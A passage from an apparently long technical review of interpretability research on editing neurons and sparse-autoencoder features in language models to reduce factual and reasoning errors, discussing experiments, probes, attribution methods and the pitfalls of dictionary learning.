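| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Silencing improved titles and author lists, barely changed DOIs and years, and made venues worse. The percentages with and without silencing are consistent with counts out of 96 to 99 references. By those counts, correct titles rose from 74 to 82 and correct author lists from 17 to 23, while correct venues fell from 40 to 34. The number of correct DOIs stayed at 53, and the percentage rose only because the total was one reference smaller. The gains for titles and author lists are each only about one standard error, assuming the two samples are independent.

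The selected neurons look much better when compared with random ones. On titles they score 22.9 points higher, but 16.4 of those points come from the harm done by silencing random neurons. That much harm is surprising from so few of the 1.77 million neurons, since Cavus and colleagues' random edit lowered Gemma's score by only about 1.4 points. The selected sets also range from 30 to 224 neurons, but there is only one set of random results, so the control can't match all of them in size.

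Silencing one field's neurons affected the other fields too. The next table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Neurons silenced | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | +6.5 | +2.7 | +6.0 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Authors | −7.2 | +6.2 | −3.1 | +2.1 | +4.2 |
| Year | +1.5 | +5.7 | −2.0 | +3.2 | +5.0 |
| Venue | −3.1 | +3.1 | −8.3 | −6.1 | −2.0 |
| DOI | +0.8 | +1.3 | −5.8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

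Silencing the author neurons produced six more correct author lists and seven fewer correct titles. Silencing the year neurons improved author lists almost as much and made years slightly worse. On average, silencing a field's own neurons raised its accuracy by 1.0 point, while silencing another field's neurons raised it by 0.3 points. This difference is negligible at this sample size, so the results are only weak evidence that each list of neurons drives the errors in its own field.

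The published figures are net accuracies, so they don't show how many right entries became wrong. It is also unclear what that would mean for this task, because the prompt asks for references on a topic and an edited model may list different papers. Title accuracy could rise because the model now cites better-known papers, even if it doesn't recall any particular paper better. Asking who wrote a named paper would avoid this problem.

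Amplification had larger effects. Quadrupling the activations of a field's neurons lowered that field's accuracy in all five cases, by 25.5 points on average. For the title neurons, this looks like general damage, because it also reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. The experimenters did not amplify random neurons for comparison. The 30 DOI neurons provide the best evidence of a specific role, because quadrupling their activations lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points and raised accuracy in every other field by 4 to 11 points. However, silencing them added no correct DOIs.

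### Choosing neurons by their effect

Probes on CETT scores rank neurons by how well they predict errors, and only a later experiment shows whether editing them does anything. The alternative is to rank neurons by their effect on the answer from the start. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, do this with a method called NeuronLLM. It works on multiple-choice questions with four options. Let $F$ be the probability of the correct option relative to the other three, and let $\hat z_j$ be neuron $j$'s normal activation. The neuron's score on one question is

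$$A_j = \frac{\hat z_j}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z_j = k\hat z_j/m}$$

This adds up the slope of $F$ over $m$ steps as the neuron goes from zero to its normal activation (Li and colleagues use 16 steps). With enough steps, the sum approaches $F(\hat z_j) - F(0)$, which is how much the probability of the correct option would fall if only that neuron were set to zero. Neurons with high positive scores are "good" and neurons with strongly negative scores are "bad". A neuron that responds to rare names but doesn't affect the answer scores zero, even if its activation predicts errors well.

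Li and colleagues used only five examples per task to find the neurons. They gave the model three versions of each example, with the options in a different order each time, to reduce the effect of lucky guesses, and added up each neuron's scores. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring and 5,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each example, discarded any neuron that was good for one example and bad for another, and summed the remaining neurons' scores across the examples. The top 100 and bottom 100 neurons made up the final lists.

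They doubled the good neurons and silenced the bad ones to improve performance, and did the reverse to degrade it. Each edit changed 100 neurons in total. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, averaged over four tasks: recognising names, finding phrase boundaries, classifying sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

| Model | Good neurons doubled | Bad neurons silenced | Both | Reverse of both |
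|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +14.3% | +10.8% | +16.7% | −51.4% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | +19.3% | +19.3% | +22.8% | −54.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | +7.9% | +3.7% | +9.2% | −33.0% |

These changes are relative, so a 16.7% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 58%. Intervening on random neurons produced average gains of less than 1%. Silencing the bad neurons alone raised accuracy in all three models. Replications of the hallucination-neuron work had looked for this effect and not found it.

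The advantage of joint control over a single list is less certain. Li and colleagues tried different proportions of good and bad neurons for the joint edit and reported the best one. If the proportions ran from all bad to all good, the joint edit could not do worse than either list alone. Trying more options would also tend to give it a small advantage, even if the two kinds of neurons didn't interact.

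Some of the improvement may also come from correcting a preference for particular option letters. If a model chooses A too often, a neuron that pushes it towards A raises the probability of the correct answer in versions where that answer is A and lowers it in the others. Since the correct answer is usually not A, the neuron will tend to end up on the bad list. Silencing it corrects real errors on multiple-choice tests, but would do nothing for an open question such as where a singer was born. Li and colleagues did find neurons that appeared in the lists for all four tasks and had similar effects on each. Letter preferences would produce this pattern, but so would generally useful neurons. They also found neurons that helped with one task and hindered another, so a list made for one kind of question may do harm on another.

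### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute a common argument for sparse features, that the computation behind a behaviour involves far too many neurons to be worth tracing. They point out that earlier comparisons tested sparse features against the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output $h$, not against the activations $z$. Each neuron writes to many coordinates of $h$, so even a computation that uses a single neuron looks spread out there. Circuits, the small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on a task, were about 100 times smaller at the same quality when the units were activations instead of output coordinates.

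A better attribution method closed most of the remaining gap. Integrated gradients, the family of methods that includes the NeuronLLM score, are noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP (relevance patching), which needs a single backward pass. The model runs normally, but RelP computes the slopes from a simplified version that holds certain quantities fixed at their current values. For example, the function SiLU, which many models use as $\sigma$, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. RelP treats this number as a constant.

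The difference can be large. At an input of −3, SiLU's output is −0.14. The ordinary slope there is −0.088, and multiplying it by the input gives an estimated contribution of +0.26, which has the wrong sign. The fixed number is 0.047, and multiplying that by −3 gives −0.14 exactly. RelP treats attention weights and the divisor in normalisation layers in the same way, and halves the slopes where two varying quantities multiply each other, so that contributions add up correctly from layer to layer. A neuron's score is then

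$$\text{RelP}_j = (z_j - z'_j)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{fixed}}}{\partial z_j}$$

where $z'_j$ is its activation on a contrasting input and $m$ is the quantity to explain. In the main test, $m$ was how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right form of a verb to the wrong one, and the contrasting input changed the subject from plural to singular or the reverse ("The parents" and "The parent").

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for the model to prefer the right verb form, counting a neuron once for each token at which it matters. Replacing all the other neurons with their averages left this preference nearly intact, while replacing only the 200 nearly eliminated it. Circuits built from sparse features of the layer's output were no smaller for the same performance.

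A single neuron can also control an answer in a predictable way. On 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, although this edit turns right answers into wrong ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues had found no such neuron on any of their tasks in GPT-2 XL.

These results weaken the general claim that neurons are the wrong unit, but they don't contradict the evidence that error signals are diffuse. Verb agreement is a single, well-defined computation that the model performs reliably, and the sentences follow a few templates, whereas wrong answers to trivia questions have many causes. Even if each error has a small circuit, that circuit can differ from one error to the next. RelP could help test whether it does, with $m$ set to the model's preference for the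 reference answer over the wrong answer it gave. If RelP identified the same neurons on many different questions, they would be far better candidates for editing than neurons that only correlate with errors.

Scores for individual neurons also ignore how edits interact. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* demonstrates this most clearly, although its "neurons" are entries of the attention heads' output vectors rather than feed-forward neurons. The method starts with the entries that have the highest individual scores, then repeatedly adjusts which entries to edit and by how much, re-estimating the effects with the current edits in place. Re-estimation was necessary because some entries with a high predicted benefit actually lowered the score of the right answer.

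The experiments tested three models on twelve tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, with no worked examples in the prompt. An answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The table shows the range of average accuracies across the models and two groups of tasks.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01–0.28 |
| Dense direction added at the best layer (two models only) | 0.33–0.63 |
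| 64 entries, chosen by individual scores | 0.53–0.74 |
| 64 entries, adjusted jointly | 0.86–0.98 |

Choosing the entries jointly mattered more here than going from a dense direction to a sparse edit. The edits corrected a great many wrong answers, but these errors were unusual in that the same models could often reach similar accuracy with ten worked examples in the prompt. The edits therefore specified the task rather than adding missing knowledge.

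### Neurons that regulate confidence

An edit can change the probability of the right answer without changing which answer the model gives. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons that do almost exactly this. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, since entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. These neurons are in the last layer and write strongly, but in directions that are almost entirely lost in the final step from residual stream to token scores.

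Entropy neurons act through the normalisation that rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the model computes token scores. If an entropy neuron adds length in a direction that doesn't affect the scores, normalisation shrinks the rest of the residual stream. This moves all the token scores closer together without changing their order.

Suppose a model scores one token 4 points higher than its only rival, which gives it a probability of 98%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the residual stream, the difference shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88%. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The neuron therefore acts as a hedge, raising the loss from 0.02 to 0.13 if the higher-scoring token is correct but lowering it from 4.02 to 2.13 if it is wrong. The same token still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change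 if the model always outputs the most probable token.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. One neuron in GPT-2 Small was especially active on repeated text, where the model becomes very confident. Preventing it from rising above its average activation reduced the entropy of the model's output by up to 70%. They also described token frequency neurons, which shift the output towards or away from each token's overall frequency. These neurons also lower confidence, which helps when the prediction is wrong and hurts when it is right.

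A search for error-correlated neurons could easily pick up such neurons, because a neuron that is more active when the model is uncertain will also be more active on wrong answers. Editing one would change the output probabilities far more than editing a random neuron would, so it could pass both a prediction test and a random control. But silencing it would only make the model more confident in the same wrong answers. Scores like NeuronLLM's may screen out some of these neurons, because a neuron that lowers confidence counts as bad on questions the model gets right and often as good on questions it gets wrong.

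### Units that track expected success

A signal that marks the step where a long mathematical solution goes wrong would be more useful than one that only predicts the final result. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for units that provide such a signal. The paper's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, and the names for two groups of them come from neuroscience.

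"Value neurons" indicate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from its current position. To find them, Xu and colleagues trained a small non-linear probe on one layer's residual stream, then removed the input coordinates to which the probe gave the least weight. The probe worked about as well with 99% of the coordinates removed. Before the model wrote anything, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.73, depending on the model and the questions.

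"Dopamine neurons" indicate how much a step has changed the chances of success:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Here $V_t$ is the probability of success after paragraph $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to 1. Xu and colleagues estimated each $V_t$ by having the model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the right answers. They trained the probe only on paragraphs that changed the estimate by more than 0.3. In their example solutions, one coordinate in layer 5 peaks where the model finds a key step and dips where it makes a mistake.

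Xu and colleagues then zeroed the top 1% of value coordinates in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model trained for reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the MATH500 benchmark, where the unedited model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value coordinates | Random coordinates | Coordinates chosen by a next-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
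| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 |

The effect on factual recall was much smaller. Zeroing the value coordinates in layer 2 changed accuracy from 42.6% to 46.2% on one factual benchmark and from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the coordinates are specific to reward rather than important to everything. But mathematical solutions are much longer than factual answers, which gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake, so output length could explain part of the difference.

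Setting a residual-stream coordinate to zero is also a much larger intervention than silencing one feed-forward neuron, because it removes what the token's initial vector and every earlier layer have written there. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. They tested several groups of these large-activation coordinates in layer 2, and ablating the most harmful group lowered MATH500 accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value coordinates. Activation size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, these ablations on mathematics show only that removing the units turns right answers into wrong ones.

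The gains in accuracy came from using the signal without editing the model. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate continuations, and the dopamine probe selected one. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% with random selection and 67.3% with selection by the model's own estimate that a candidate was correct. Xu and colleagues used the layer where the probe worked best, which may slightly inflate the result. Even so, a signal that marks bad steps can evidently reduce errors by letting the model try again, whether or not editing its units would help.

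### What the successful edits have in common

The edits that clearly raised accuracy did so on tasks where the right answer was already available to the model. NeuronLLM tested models on questions that listed the right answer among four options, and the models with edited attention heads could often do their tasks when given worked examples. Neither result suggests that editing neurons could supply a fact the model never learned.

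The other shared condition is selection by effect. In both cases, the experimenters first defined what they wanted to increase, such as the probability of the correct option, and then looked for units that increased it. This requires reference answers and a separate search for each task, but only a few examples (five per task were enough for NeuronLLM). The citation study selected neurons by correlation instead. It used a much more careful statistical procedure, but its gains could be due to chance.

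It is also easier for an edit to succeed when the model's starting accuracy is low, because there are fewer right answers to disrupt. Before the attention-head edits, Qwen 3 got about 4% of answers right on the tasks that required it to produce something not in the prompt. In the citation experiment, Qwen2.5-32B already got 76% of titles right before any edit.

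## How sparse decomposition can concentrate a spread-out signal

An error signal spread over many neurons may still lie along a single direction in activation space. One way to look for that direction is to compare the model's activations on answers labelled right and wrong. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, only a large sample of the model's activations on ordinary text.

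### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector $x$ at one token, usually from the residual stream, and rewrites it in two steps. *LangFIR* (2026), which uses sparse features to control the language a model writes in, gives the standard form:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For each feature, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ and adds a bias. The ReLU then sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature activations $f$. The decoder multiplies each activation $f_j$ by the feature's direction $v_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. These directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than $x$ has entries. A public dictionary for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 directions for a residual stream with 768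 entries.

The threshold lets so many directions share the space. Suppose a decoder has three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, and the encoder uses the same directions with no bias. If $x$ is twice the first direction, the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. The threshold removes the negative values, and the decoder returns $x$ exactly. But if $x$ is twice the first direction plus twice the second, the sums are 1, 1 and −2, and the decoder returns only half of $x$. Like superposition, decomposition works best when few features are active at once.

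Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) writes as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1\,\right]$$

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations, and it keeps most of them at zero, as it does with the weights of a sparse probe. Training usually also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction's length.

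The L1 penalty also makes the activations too small. If a single feature is present in amount $a$ and its activation is $f$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage on a small synthetic model by fixing which features were active and refitting only their amounts. Refitting raised the activations by 22.5% on average, so setting a feature shrunk by this much to zero would remove only about four fifths of its contribution.

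Two common variants control sparsity without this penalty on size. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero. In Bal's test, refitting lowered its activations by only 0.05%. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 2, a weighted sum of 1.9 gives an activation of 0, and a sum of 2.1 gives 2.1.

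A transcoder has similar parts, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe the layer's computation and not just the contents of one vector.

### Editing one feature

The reconstruction is never exact. The difference $e = x - \hat x$ is the reconstruction error, which has nothing to do with wrong answers. To edit feature $j$, one changes its activation from $f_j$ to $f'_j$, decodes, and adds $e$ back:

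$$x' = \hat x + (f'_j - f_j)\,v_j + e = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,v_j$$

The reconstruction cancels out, so the edit only moves $x$ along one direction. Setting $f'_j$ to zero ablates the feature, which has no effect if the feature was already inactive. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tries to make a model recognise hazards it misses. Instead of ablating features, it sets selected ones to one or two times their average activation on hazards the model does recognise.

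Leaving out $e$ would change the model's behaviour before any edit. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) replaced the residual stream at a middle layer with its reconstruction in nine models. The prediction loss rose by 0.08 to 0.24 per token, meaning the geometric mean probability of the actual next token fell by 8% to 21%. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of editing one feature. For experiments on several layers at once, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes $e$ on the original input and holds it fixed, so the model gives its usual outputs until someone changes a feature.

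Keeping $e$ also has a drawback, because part of an error signal could be in $e$, and editing a feature would leave that part unchanged. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work showing that much of $e$ is linearly predictable from $x$, so it isn't random noise.

### What a dictionary adds to a probe

Suppose a feature linked to one cause of error adds 0.1 to each of 100 neurons, and each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single neuron then has an effect size of $d = 0.1$ and an AUROC of 0.53. The feature's direction, scaled to length 1, has an entry of 0.1 for every neuron. Projecting the activations onto it gives

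$$\text{difference} = 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1, \qquad \text{noise} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$$

so the direction has $d = 1$ and an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting the feature changes each neuron by 0.1. Silencing the 100 neurons would typically change each by about 1 and remove everything else they carry.

With enough labelled answers, a supervised probe would find the same direction and reach the same AUROC. The dictionary adds no information to the activations, and its threshold can lose some. If the feature is active only above 1, it will be zero on half of the wrong answers and 84% of the right ones, and these ties lower its AUROC to 0.68.

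The dictionary has an advantage when labels are scarce. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, a probe that weights each neuron by its measured difference would reach an AUROC of only about 0.69, because the measured differences are noisy. The experimenters could still pick out the sparse feature, because its $d$ is close to 1, while the largest chance value among 16,384 features would be about 0.4.

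A dictionary's main benefit is that it can separate several causes of error. Suppose half of the wrong answers come from confusing two people with the same surname and the other half from sign errors. The two causes each add 1 along perpendicular directions, $v_A$ and $v_B$ respectively, and the noise is as before. The best single direction for detecting errors is halfway between them and has an AUROC of 0.69. Each feature alone has an AUROC of only 0.63 because it covers half of the errors.

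For editing, the features are better. Removing the probe's direction from a surname error gives

$$v_A - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_A + v_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}v_A - \tfrac{1}{2}v_B$$

Removing the probe's direction leaves half of the surname signal and pushes the unrelated sign-slip signal below zero. Setting the surname feature to zero removes all of $v_A$ and leaves $v_B$ unchanged. With $m$ equally common causes, removing the probe's direction eliminates only $1/m$ of the active cause's signal and shifts each of the others by $-1/m$.

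Experimenters who knew the causes could label them, train a separate probe for each and make the same edit. The dictionary is most useful when nobody knows the causes in advance. With either method, removing the signal of a mix-up doesn't guarantee that the model will name the right person.

### When an edit to a feature can work

An edit to one or a few sparse features can correct errors only under four conditions.

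| Condition | If it fails | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The errors have one or a few causes | Each feature covers few of the errors | Count the features needed to match a probe |
| The dictionary has a feature for the cause | The signal is divided among features or left in $e$ | Compare dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs |
| The feature is active when the error happens | Setting it to zero changes nothing | Measure how often it is active on such errors |
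| Later layers use the feature | The activations change but the answer doesn't | Edit it and compare with random features |

If correctness depends on many features jointly, decomposition replaces a signal spread over many neurons with one spread over many features. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports something like this in GPT-2 Small. Of 24,576 features, 307 correlated significantly with correctness, but the strongest correlation was 0.24, so no feature explained more than 6% of the variance. A linear probe explained more than 35%. The comparison favors the probe, because the features came from layer 6 and the probe works best at layer 11. The figures also don't show that predicting correctness takes hundreds of features, since seven independent features that each correlated with it as strongly as the best one would be enough to explain 35% of the variance.

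Some of these features may track the kind of answer rather than its correctness, because the ones associated with right answers represented things like named entities and numerical expressions.

Delisle and Tan found a much more concentrated signal. They copied the activations of a few features from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to flip the model's choice between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if it flipped the choice and copying from a sentence with a different non-subject noun did not. In Gemma-2-2B, editing five features succeeded in 65% of cases, and editing a single feature did almost as well. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, but their circuit spanned the whole model, while Delisle and Tan edited one layer.

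The same approach mostly failed when the model had to work out which of two people was receiving something. In a version of the experiment with both tasks, edits to Gemma-2-2B succeeded in 77% of cases on verbs and 3% on names, and no model exceeded 13% on names. The experiment considered only the 50 features at one layer that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, so better features for names may exist elsewhere. Both tasks also involved changing a right answer into the one that would fit another sentence, which is easier to arrange than correcting a mistake.

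### Whether the dictionary contains the right features

In theory, a neuron that mixes $n$ independent features equally has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them, or 0.58 for three features. Dictionaries can recover the individual features well in small synthetic networks, where the experimenters know the true features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained networks to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. In all the networks, the dictionary features matched the true ones better than the neurons did.

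Networks trained from different starting points also spread the same features across their neurons in different ways. With 16 or 32 neurons, two such networks matched much more closely when compared by feature than by neuron, but with 8 neurons the decomposition made the match worse. A list of error features may therefore transfer to another model when a list of neurons does not.

Nobody knows a language model's true features, and a dictionary may learn incorrect ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that this happens when the number of active features is set incorrectly. If the number is too small, the dictionary could use one direction to represent two true features that often occur together, since this takes only one active feature. Editing that learned feature would then change both true features.

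Arora and colleagues name splitting and absorption as drawbacks of learned dictionaries. Splitting replaces a general feature with several specific ones. A feature for invented dates might become separate features for invented birth dates, battle dates and company founding dates, and editing one would leave the others unchanged.

In absorption, a general feature stays inactive wherever a more specific one is active, because the specific feature's direction already includes the general one. The L1 penalty encourages this. Two perpendicular features with activations of 1 have a total penalty of $2\lambda$, whereas one feature along their combined direction has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. A feature for invented dates could then activate on all of them except invented birth dates. Bal cites earlier work in which changing the dictionary's size or sparsity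 didn't solve this problem.

Some dictionaries are also not very sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens represent something real, such as position in the text. In the GPT-2 dictionary from *The Confidence Manifold*, 2,706 features were active more than 10% of the time, and another 21,857 were active between 1% and 10% of the time. This means that at least 489 features were active on average, in a residual stream with 768 dimensions. If more features are active than there are dimensions, infinitely many combinations of activations give the same vector, so the activation of any one feature means little.

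Even a fairly sparse dictionary leaves many candidates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used dictionaries with about 100 active features per token and layer in Gemma-2-2B. For each example, 10,700 to 31,100 features across layers and tokens differed between the original and altered inputs.

### Dictionaries distorted by massive activations

In many models, a few entries of the residual stream become extremely large at certain tokens. Because of these massive activations, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan tested. A dictionary can then score very well by reconstructing that direction and little else. Their dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A subtle signal about wrong answers could easily be in that unexplained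 variance.

The dominant direction also distorts the choice of features. A TopK dictionary can rebuild it from one feature, or from several that point partly along it and cancel each other out in other directions, and different training runs produce different sets. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much ablating them (setting them to zero) damaged text prediction. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a dictionary from another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Removing only the part of a top feature outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage in four models, which suggests that ablation mainly upsets the cancellation. A large ablation effect can therefore be an artifact of the dictionary.

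The table gives the success rates, in percent, for editing verb agreement with five features. The corrected ranking leaves out features that point noticeably along the dominant direction.

| Model | Original ranking | Corrected ranking | Corrected ranking, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 | 78.7 |

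In the first three models, the dictionary contained useful features, but the ranking had placed them too low. Doubling the strength of the original edits hardly helped, and editing random features never worked. The correction was not enough in Pythia-160M, where no edit worked.

These edits kept the reconstruction error $e$. When Delisle and Tan instead edited the reconstruction and left out $e$, the corrected ranking did better in all four models, with success rates of 34%, 67%, 17% and 77%. Part of the reason may be that $e$ still carried information about the original subject, but the test sentences and the rule for choosing features also differed.

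Using features to classify text suffers much less than editing them. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features chosen for each of four text classification tasks. Training the dictionary without the dominant direction changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. A dictionary can therefore be good enough for detecting errors and still lead us to edit the wrong features.

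The distortion depends on the model and the training method. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top features recurred from run to run. With the L1 penalty, 95% to 100% recurred in every model, because the penalty grows with total activation, and several partly aligned features need more total activation than one well-aligned feature. L1 dictionaries underestimate activations but seem to give more reproducible features, which is a reasonable trade-off when choosing features to edit.

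### Features that never activate

A dictionary can contain the right direction for a feature that never becomes active. Bal studied this in a synthetic model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. He trained one good TopK dictionary and one deliberately poor one, and counted a true feature as recovered if any dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

In the final audit, the good dictionary recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching dictionary features never activated when the true feature was present, despite cosines above 0.999. In the poor dictionary, this happened with 3 of the 18 recovered features. Bal also reports "up to 77%", which is 17 of all 22 matches in an earlier run, but he identifies only one of those 17 as meeting the 0.90 criterion.

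The model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the dictionary used a single direction for each pair. Because the threshold passes only positive values, the dictionary feature activated for one member of the pair and never for the second, so setting the dictionary feature to zero had no effect on the second. However, pushing the activations the opposite way along the same direction raised the second member's output, in one case by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

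A search that compares feature activations on wrong and right answers would miss such a feature, because its activation is zero on both. A linear probe on the original activations would still detect the signal, since it can give the direction a negative weight.

Bal found weaker signs of the same problem in GPT-2 Small. Of 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, only seven matched a dictionary feature with a cosine of at least 0.5. One of the seven matches never activated, but seven is far too few to estimate how often that happens (the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 58%). Setting a matching feature to zero typically affected words for its own concept only 1.6 times as much as words for the other concepts. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Each concept direction came from only eight positive and eight negative prompts,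 so the poor matches may be due as much to those directions as to the dictionary.

### Whether later layers use feature directions

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether models respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. They use "error correction" to mean suppressing interference between features, not fixing wrong answers. A model that computes with features in superposition should respond to each feature but not to small random mixtures of them.

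They rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far they had to rotate it before the second-to-last layer changed by a set amount. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the parts of the rotation along the two directions, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone. The response reaches the set amount when

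$$r_1^{\,p} + r_2^{\,p} = 1$$

With $p = 2$, a mixture is as effective as either direction alone. With a larger $p$, a mixture needs a stronger push to have the same effect, and for an equal mixture the push must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| From contrasting prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 6% |
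| Sparse features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Random | 2.03 | 1% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 1% |

The preference for features is real but small. It may be larger for the model's true features, because imperfect estimates of a direction bring $p$ closer to 2. In a synthetic model with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, or 12% to 15% extra push. The directions from contrasting prompts also had $p$ above 2 in five other models, but the test of sparse features covered only the 33 most active ones in one layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that general robustness to small changes could explain part of the pattern. Their experiment didn't measure whether any answer was right, so the results only make it more plausible that later layers use feature directions at all.

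Steering experiments test this more directly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse features are much better at introducing a concept, such as baseball, into a model's text than an earlier benchmark study had found. The improvement came with a new method that labels features using labelled datasets instead of a language model's descriptions. Steering was still slightly less effective than asking for the concept in the prompt.

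An edit can also raise measured accuracy without improving the model's reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identified sparse features that became more active when a small Qwen 2.5 model was trained on mathematics. Adding these features' directions to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly more than the 17.5% it reached through training. But answers counted only if they were in a required format, and the share in that format rose from 9% to 60%. When format was ignored, accuracy changed only modestly. The later layers clearly used these features, but most of the errors the edit corrected were in how the answer was presented. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) screens error-predicting features for artifacts before testing whether editing them fixes multiple-choice answers.

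## Sparse features for errors with an identifiable cause

Sparse features should be most likely to outperform neurons when many errors share an identifiable cause. One such cause is a question about a person, film or song that the model has no information about. Another is a cue that happened to correlate with the right label in the training data, such as gender in a set of biographies. Editing features has had clear effects in both cases. For wrong reasoning steps, most of the evidence is about detecting them.

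### Questions about unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows an entity. They had Gemma 2 models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" for basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded everything in between. Using public sparse autoencoders, they decomposed the residual stream at the last token of each name and gave each feature a separation score:

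$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ and $f_j^{\text{known}}$ are the shares of unknown and known entities on which feature $j$ is active. A feature that is active on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones has $s_j = 0.7$. A detector that uses only whether the feature is active has an AUROC of $(1 + s_j)/2$, which is 0.85 in this example.

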